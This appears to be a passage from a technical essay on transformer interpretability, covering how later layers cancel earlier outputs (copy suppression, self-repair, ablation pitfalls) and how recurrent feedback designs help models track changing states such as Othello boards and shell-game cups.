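Most of this opposition probably doesn't correct outdated states. It occurs at nearly every token of ordinary encyclopedia text, where few sentences change a fact that an earlier one stated, and it also appears in a short tutorial on writing neural networks in PyTorch. If it mainly served to correct outdated states, we would expect much less of it in texts like these.

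Propose and reject doesn't involve outdated information either. "Thousand" was never the right description of 1,808,202, so it would be a guess from an unfinished computation. A network could remove such guesses without ever correcting a fact that had changed. It could also use the same mechanism to do both, and the cosine similarity wouldn't distinguish the two.

In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) compared each layer's contribution with the whole residual stream, instead of with the previous contribution alone. They used Llama 3.1 70B and ten maths problems. In much of the first half of the network, the layers' contributions partly oppose what is already in the stream, and around the middle they switch to reinforcing it. The researchers describe the opposing contributions as erasing, with two caveats. Models probably store many features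 in overlapping directions, and a layer that writes new features while erasing old ones will show only the erasing.

In their other experiments, skipping layers in the second half of the network at earlier tokens had almost no effect on computations at later tokens, apart from a few layers at the very top. If the same is true when a text describes a changing situation, correcting an outdated fact in the second half could fix the model's next word but would do little for later tokens that read from the same position.

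*Wrong Before Right* (Deng, 2026), a preprint covering 17 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, shows more clearly what later layers overturn. On some questions, support for the right answer falls in the middle layers and the late layers restore it. Where this dip was large, the model's answer was three to seven times as likely to change when Deng compressed or removed parts of the network, such as its late layers. So late layers sometimes overturn a wrong answer. But these results don't show that the wrong answers were outdated, because an answer can be wrong in the middle layers without ever having been right.

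### Heads that cancel one particular output

Earlier studies of smaller models traced the cancelling to individual attention heads. Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, examined a four-layer language model built like GPT-2. They tracked how much of one first-layer head's output $b$ was still in the stream $x$ using the ratio

$$\frac{x \cdot b}{\lVert b \rVert^{2}}.$$

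The ratio stayed close to 1 through the second layer, then fell almost to zero because six of the eight heads in the third layer together removed about 90.7% of the first head's output. When the researchers removed that output from the input those six heads copy, 91% of it remained after the third layer's attention, compared with 12% normally. So the six heads read the output and write its negative.

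One possible reason for the cancelling is that the residual stream has limited room. Once information has served its purpose, a later layer can remove it to free a direction for something new. The removed information would then be used up rather than outdated. Patrawala and colleagues have since found cancelling in much larger models, but there it comes one layer later instead of two, which leaves very little opportunity for other components to use the information, and MLPs do most of the cancelling.

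Janiak and colleagues also showed how erasure can make direct attribution misleading. For the prompt "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", direct attribution indicates that the first-layer head favours "bottom" over "top". But the result is the same when the head's input is replaced with unrelated text, so the head can't be using the sentence to favour "bottom". The third layer cancels most of the head's apparent contribution.

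*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) describes an attention head in GPT-2 Small that lowers the score of a word if earlier layers predict it and it already appears in the text. Given "All's fair in love and", the earlier layers predict "love". The head attends back to "love" and lowers its score, which makes "war" more likely. This behaviour accounts for 76.9% of the head's effect on the model's predictions over a broad sample of web text.

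Copy suppression could help when the repeated word is an outdated value, but the mechanism doesn't check whether the value is outdated. The current value is usually in the text as well, and the head will suppress it if the earlier layers predict it strongly. For example, when the model has to complete a sentence in which John and Mary go shopping and Mary gives some milk to someone, this head and a similar one push against predicting "John", the right answer. The remove tag in CodeLlama is closer to a correction, because a sentence about a removal triggers it.

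### Self-repair

These cancelling parts make a model less sensitive to losing a layer. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues removed single attention layers from a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model as it completed factual statements, replacing each layer's output with its output on other prompts. A later attention layer often increased its own contribution to the right answer, and MLPs that had been lowering that answer's score lowered it less. In the middle layers, where the effect was strongest, the two changes together restored about 70% of the lost score.

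Such self-repair doesn't require dropout, since the Chinchilla model showed it despite being trained without dropout. Researchers had earlier suspected that dropout was the cause. Nanda had also suspected that dropout caused a similar change in the last MLP of Othello-GPT, but that change may have been unrelated to dropout.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, then removed individual heads in several models on ordinary text. They measure self-repair as

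$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE},$$

where ΔDE is the change in the head's direct effect, meaning what the head itself adds to the right word's score. If a head adds 0.5 and removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed some, but it was incomplete and varied enormously from one token to the next. Sometimes the model even did better without the head.

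Part of it involves no response from any other component. Normalisation divides the final stream by its length, and removing a head usually makes the stream shorter, so everything else counts for more. Suppose the right word has a score of 10, the head supplied 0.5 of it, and the remaining stream is scaled up by 2%. The score changes by

$$0.02 \times 10 - 1.02 \times 0.5 = -0.31,$$

which looks like 0.19 of self-repair. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat the figure as a rough indication.

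Cancelling explains another part of self-repair. If a head raises a word's score and a later component lowers it in response, removing the head also removes the lowering. On sentences like the one about John and Mary, McDougall and colleagues attribute 39% of the self-repair to the two suppressing heads. Rushing and Nanda found that small groups of MLP neurons do something similar on ordinary text. The neurons involved vary with the text. For one head, no neuron was among the ten most important on more than 16% of the tokens they checked.

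### How self-repair hides what a component does

Self-repair can make an ablation study understate a component's importance. Suppose a head in Othello-GPT writes an outdated "D3 is black" with strength 1.0, and an MLP reads this and writes in the opposite direction with strength 0.7, leaving 0.3. Removing the head also removes the MLP's correction, so the residual stream after the MLP changes by only 0.3, and the head looks far less active than it is.

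Removing the MLP instead would expose the full 1.0, unless the network has a backup. If a second neuron registers the capture whenever the first fails to, removing either one alone changes nothing, and an experimenter might conclude that neither corrects anything. Backup neurons may partly explain why removing a single rule neuron from Othello-GPT's middle layers had so little effect on the corresponding move, although the neurons might simply duplicate one another.

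For the outdated head, one can run both a direct and a causal ablation. The direct ablation holds the later components fixed and gives 1.0, while the causal one lets them recompute and gives 0.3. The gap matters for a conjecture about compensation because it shows how strongly the later layers normally counteract the outdated colour. For the backup, one has to remove both neurons together.

Rushing and Nanda recommend either freezing the normalisation or replacing a component's output with its output on a different input. Replacing it with zeros distorts the length of the residual stream most. They also suggest changing only one path between two components at a time. Ablation is still useful because self-repair is usually partial, so a component that matters a lot will still tend to stand out.

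### Would Othello-GPT show the same opposition?

Patrawala and colleagues don't test Othello-GPT, and it may not show the pattern, since GPT-2 doesn't. The 8-layer Othello-GPT resembles GPT-2 in its general design, including its position embedding, and was trained with dropout. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that dropout may explain why GPT-2 and Phi are exceptions. Phi-3 is more informative than GPT-2 on this point because its design is based on Llama 2, with dropout added after each attention step and MLP.

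Dropout could plausibly matter because it makes cancellation less reliable. If training randomly switches off a tenth of the numbers a layer writes, a tenth of any cancelling vector goes missing each time, and the old value stays in those positions. A network trained this way does better if it avoids writing things it will need to cancel. But nobody seems to have tested this by training the same language model with and without dropout, and two families of models are limited evidence.

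Othello-GPT offers a fairly good natural test of whether dropout prevents later layers from opposing earlier ones, because He and colleagues trained their 6-layer version without dropout. If it does, the 6-layer model could show this opposition while the 8-layer model doesn't. The conjecture about outdated boards came from the 6-layer model, so a negative result in the 8-layer model wouldn't rule it out. But the two models also differ in size, so retraining one of them with the dropout setting changed would be a cleaner comparison.

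Both models could still correct outdated colours even if neither shows opposition on average. GPT-2 Small lacks the general pattern but has a head that mainly cancels what earlier layers predict. One tile is also a very small part of what a layer writes. If a layer writes 20 features of equal strength and the next layer cancels one of them while writing 19 new ones, the similarity between the two layers' outputs is only −0.05.

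Measuring the opposition along the directions that encode disc colours would be more useful. This is easier in Othello-GPT than in language models because probes already supply a direction $d$ for every tile. One could select positions where attention has just written a tile's old colour and check whether each later sublayer writes the opposite way along $d$. Checking sublayers separately would catch corrections within a layer. One could then compare these tiles with tiles that have kept their colour at the same point in the game. If the later sublayers oppose what was written equally in both cases, they are probably just limiting how strongly the stream represents any colour. If they oppose it mainly on captured tiles, and cancelling only that opposition makes the model predict moves for the old board, then the opposition is correcting outdated information.

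## Would feeding the state back into the model remove the problem?

If Othello-GPT could feed its completed board from move 3 into the first layer at move 4, the early layers would no longer have to rebuild the board from older, incomplete information. The model could work out which discs the new move flips and update the previous board. The same layers could repeat this at every move, however long the game.

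A model can feed its state back as written text, through connections from late layers to early ones, or in a vector that a layer carries from one step to the next. These methods use extra tokens, slow down training, or limit the kind of update the model can make.

### Writing the state out as text

A language model that uses chain of thought, meaning that it reasons in text before it answers, can write down the state after each change. This text becomes part of its input, so the state re-enters the network at the first layer. This requires no change to the architecture, but each token carries at most $\log_2 |V|$ bits, where $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026, *Full-bandwidth Transformer*). An Othello board takes about 99 bits to specify, and a word from Othello-GPT's vocabulary of 60 carries fewer than six. The model would therefore have to write at least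 17 words to record the board after every move, compared with one word for the move itself.

In *Recurrent Vision Language Models Solve the Shell Game*, Ye, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured how much written reasoning helps. A ball is under one of three identical cups, the cups change places several times, and the model has to say where the ball is. Models that answered immediately scored between 15% and 42%, about what guessing would give. With reasoning, Claude Opus 5.5 got 96% of the five-swap cup videos right, but used nearly 1,000 tokens per video. It fell to 34% on cup videos with 16 swaps and 40% on picture sequences with 50. GPT-6 Sol scored 78% on those videos and 97% on the picture sequences, so a model can keep track of a state through 50 changes by reasoning in writing. The scores alone don't show whether Claude lost track of the ball or misread some of the swaps.

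A model also has to write the state down often. In *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs*, Siems, Grazzi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small Qwen3 transformer on Python sessions in which commands shuffle five variables and print statements reveal part of the current order. When each command swapped just two variables, accuracy fell as the gap between printouts grew from one command to four. When the commands shuffled all five, the model failed with any gap.

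A model may fail to use a state even when it is in the text. Mozer and colleagues describe a guessing game in which Gemini 3 Thinking wrote in its reasoning that its secret number was 42, then answered "lower" when the player guessed 42. This is a single anecdote, and the number was not outdated, but written states can become outdated too. A model that notes the ball's position after every swap has 50 notes in its context after 50 swaps, and only the last is sure to be right. This resembles the tests in which researchers overwrote a variable many times and models returned old values. The comparison is indirect, because those values came from the prompt, while a model's own latest note usually comes just before the next step, where it should be easier to find.

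### Why looping doesn't help later positions

A looped transformer runs the same layers several times at each position before it produces an output. Running an 8-layer model twice gives it the depth of a 16-layer one, but each layer still reads earlier positions only at its own depth. On the second pass, layer 3 acts as layer 11 and reads only what earlier positions held on entering layer 11. A state that earlier positions complete in layer 14 is still unavailable to later positions before layer 15.

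Mozer and colleagues conclude that looping postpones the depth limit without removing it, because each new state may still need a higher layer than the last. If each move takes one layer, an 8-layer model would need eight passes at every position to track a 59-move game. Combining updates in parallel can reduce the number of passes, but a long enough sequence still uses up the available depth.

Ye and colleagues compared looping with other changes to the open model Qwen3.5-4B. They trained every version on the same games, with up to 30 swaps in the picture sequences and up to eight in the videos. The accuracies below are percentages.

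| Change to the model | Training time per step | Pictures, 10 swaps | Pictures, 50 swaps | Videos, 16 swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0× | 91.6 | 38 | 37 |
| Runs all layers twice | 1.8× | 57.4 | 42 | 31 |
| Allows negative eigenvalues in its recurrent layers | 1.0× | 98.8 | 49 | 30 |
| Passes memory tokens forward | 6.8× | 69.6 | 34 | 35 |
| Lets attention read each layer's own past outputs | 2.5× | 99.6 | 99 | 91 |

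Looping made the model worse on short games and barely changed its score on long ones. Adding depth alone did not fix the problem here, though a model trained with loops from the start might do better.

### Letting early layers read late results

The Feedback Transformer (Fan and colleagues, 2020) adds up the outputs of all layers at a position into one memory vector. Every layer at later positions, including the first layer, can read that vector. Newer designs feed back the output of only one layer. Wang and colleagues combine the last layer's output with the next token's embedding, while *T^2MLR* (Cai, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) sends a middle layer's output to an earlier layer at the next position.

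The last layer may not be the best source of the state to feed back. *Attention Latent Feedback* (Xiong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested one block at a time as the source in two language models. Prediction error was lowest with the seventh of eight blocks in one model and the eighth of ten in the other. The paper suggests that the final output is too specialised for predicting the next token. In Othello-GPT, a middle layer would probably also be a better source than the last, because the last layers turn the board into a list of legal moves.

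Ye and colleagues made a smaller change. In their model, layer 4 reads what earlier positions held on leaving layer 4, instead of what they held on entering it. The result at one step then depends directly on the result of the same layer at the step before:

$$z_t = f(x_t, z_1, \dots, z_{t-1}),$$

where $x_t$ is the layer's input for one group of video frames (or one picture) and $z_t$ is its output. The layer can therefore update the state once per group without moving it any higher.

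Linear probes confirmed the difference. In the ordinary model, the first layer where a probe could read the ball's position moved up by about one attention layer for every two swaps, and after about ten swaps a probe could not read it at any layer. This is close to the diagonal that the depth argument predicts. With feedback, a probe could read the position after the fourth attention layer with about 95% accuracy throughout 100-swap games.

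Feedback also lets a model combine a running state with retrieval from the text. Cai and colleagues gave small models a dictionary that assigns a string to each of the 120 possible orders of five objects, followed by a series of shuffles. After every shuffle, the model had to give the current order and its string from the dictionary. A four-layer transformer with feedback produced almost perfect sequences up to the longest training length, 32 shuffles. An ordinary transformer and an LSTM (an older kind of recurrent network) of the same size failed to learn the task, even with more than twice as many training steps.

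### The cost of training with feedback

With feedback, a model has to finish position 3 before it can process position 4, so it can no longer train on all positions at once. This adds little time when the model is generating text, since it already works one token at a time. But Ye and colleagues estimate that updating at every token would make each training step about 50 times slower, so they update once per group of frames.

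Tang and Lu (2026), in *Turbo Connection*, also process tokens in groups. They added connections from several late layers to several early ones and trained models to decide whether a string of up to 70 digits contains an odd number of 1s. The state is a single bit that flips at every 1. Qwen3-1.7B scored 53.78% after ordinary fine-tuning, close to chance, and 100% with the connections. In a smaller Llama model, groups of four tokens made each training step 4.87 times as long, while groups of 16 made it 1.36 times as long. But with strong connections, the larger groups reduced accuracy from 92.87% to 51%. Weaker connections gave almost 99%.

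Another approach is to process the whole sequence several times in parallel. The first pass has no feedback. On each later pass, every position receives the late-layer result that its predecessor computed on the previous pass. Each pass carries exact feedback one token further, so an exact result for 59 moves would take 59 passes. Xiong and colleagues use only two passes, during the last quarter of training, which raises the total training computation by 25% and the computation for generating each token by about 1%. Average accuracy on 17 language tasks rose from 45.1% to 47.0% in their largest model, but those tasks don't test whether the model can track a state through dozens of changes. Wang and colleagues found that a model trained with at most two passes became unstable when the feedback continued for longer. Using three passes for 3% of the training batches fixed this.

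A model with feedback can use fewer layers, which may offset some of the extra resources that feedback requires. Anokhin, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers*, compared models with similar amounts of computation per step on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. Models that carried a state forward reached their best scores with two to four layers, while the others scored lower and, with the largest budget, were still improving at 16 layers. A two-layer model began with less complete plans than a four-layer one but caught up within a few moves. Fewer layers also shorten the wait at each token during training.

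### Carrying a state vector forward

A recurrent layer keeps its own memory and updates it at each step, so the state can stay in one layer for the whole sequence. In DeltaNet, a design that several recent language models build on, the memory is a matrix $H$ that stores values under keys:

$$H_t = (I - \beta k k^{\top}) H_{t-1} + \beta k v^{\top}.$$

The layer computes the key $k$ (a vector of length one), the new value $v$ and the strength $\beta$ from its input at that step. The value stored under $k$ then changes from $v_{\text{old}}$ to

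$$(1 - \beta)\, v_{\text{old}} + \beta v.$$

The layer keeps the old value when $\beta = 0$ and replaces it entirely when $\beta = 1$. An ordinary transformer cannot overwrite its earlier positions this way. When $\beta = 2$ and $v = 0$, the layer reverses the sign of the old value, which is the update that the mine/yours label of an unchanged disc needs at every move.

Earlier versions limited $\beta$ to between 0 and 1, so the matrix that multiplies $H_{t-1}$ had no negative eigenvalues and could weaken a value but never reverse it. *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues* (2024) proves that such layers, at finite precision, can't solve the odd-or-even task for strings of every length. According to *DeltaProduct* (2025), raising the limit on $\beta$ to 2 lets a single layer solve the task and track any series of two-object swaps.

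Because these updates are linear, a computer can combine them, like shuffles, before it knows the state, so training remains parallel. Siems and colleagues trained models with 280 million parameters on Python sessions of up to 64 commands that shuffle five variables, and tested them on sessions of 128 commands that printed part of the order only once every 16 commands. DeltaNet with the wider range of $\beta$ tracked the variables reliably in all five training runs, while the narrower version and a transformer did not. A single head in its twelfth layer did the tracking. Capping that head's $\beta$ at 1 sharply reduced accuracy, while doing the same to any other head in the layer had no effect.

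The same change helped much less in Ye and colleagues' model, which reached 98.8% on ten swaps but only 49% on 50. This may be because they changed the recurrent layers of an existing model and fine-tuned it on images, whereas Siems and colleagues trained theirs from scratch on code. Qwen3.5-4B already has 24 recurrent layers of the narrower kind, so a memory that moves forward is not enough by itself.

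A DeltaNet layer is also limited in Othello because it computes $k$, $v$ and $\beta$ from its input, without using $H$. It could overwrite the colour of D5 as soon as its input indicated that D5 had been captured, but detecting the capture requires the board state. A higher layer could use the board state stored by a lower one, but a chain of dependent captures might again require more layers than the model has.

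### What the survey of designs recommends

Mozer and colleagues classify recurrent designs by how many tokens the model processes per recurrent update and by whether information travels through depth, from step to step, or both. Looping carries information through depth, DeltaNet carries it from step to step, and the Feedback Transformer does both. They argue that tracking a state indefinitely under an arbitrary update rule requires both recurrence and some sequential processing during training, so no fully parallel method can do it.

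They consider written reasoning wasteful for tracking ordinary facts, though suitable for a calculus problem. Their recommendations include mixing attention with DeltaNet-like layers that allow negative eigenvalues, updating the state once per chunk of text (such as a sentence), and adding recurrence only late in training. They also suggest training objectives that help ordinary transformers approximate state tracking.

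The shell-game results support the second recommendation most clearly. Updating once per group of frames took 2.5 times as much training time per step and worked on games much longer than those used in training. But the frames in that task divide neatly into groups, whereas a single sentence can change several facts that depend on one another.

### What feedback would not fix

Feeding the previous board back into Othello-GPT would remove the need to rebuild it, but that board is outdated wherever the new move captures a disc. The model would still have to find those discs and cancel their old colours.

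A wrong state would also carry forward. Ye and colleagues copied the recurrent state from one game into another halfway through, and 98% of the later answers switched to match the game the state came from. The model applied each new swap to the position it had received. The swaps in a shell game can't reveal such a mistake, because every swap is possible wherever the ball is. In Othello, however, a move that looks illegal on the stored board is a sign that the board is wrong.

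Small errors can build up over a long sequence in the same way. If every update were equally likely to fail, accuracy would fall from 99% after 50 swaps to about 98% after 100. Ye and colleagues measured 84%, so the updates themselves became less reliable in games far longer than those in training.

Old information also remains available to attention. Wang and colleagues stress that their design keeps every earlier state readable by later tokens and adds no register that the model can overwrite. A remove tag like the one in CodeLlama would also stay on its token. A model can learn to read mostly from recent positions, as Ye and colleagues' did, but deleting the older ones can lower accuracy. When they kept only the last eight groups of frames, accuracy on 50-swap games fell from 99% to 91%, and with only four it fell to 55%.

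A model that favours the latest state may do worse on questions about the past. On a general test of video understanding, Ye and colleagues' feedback model scored 1.8 percentage points lower overall than the ordinary model. It did 5.8 points better on questions about misleading actions, where the resulting state matters, but 7.7 points worse on questions about the order of events.
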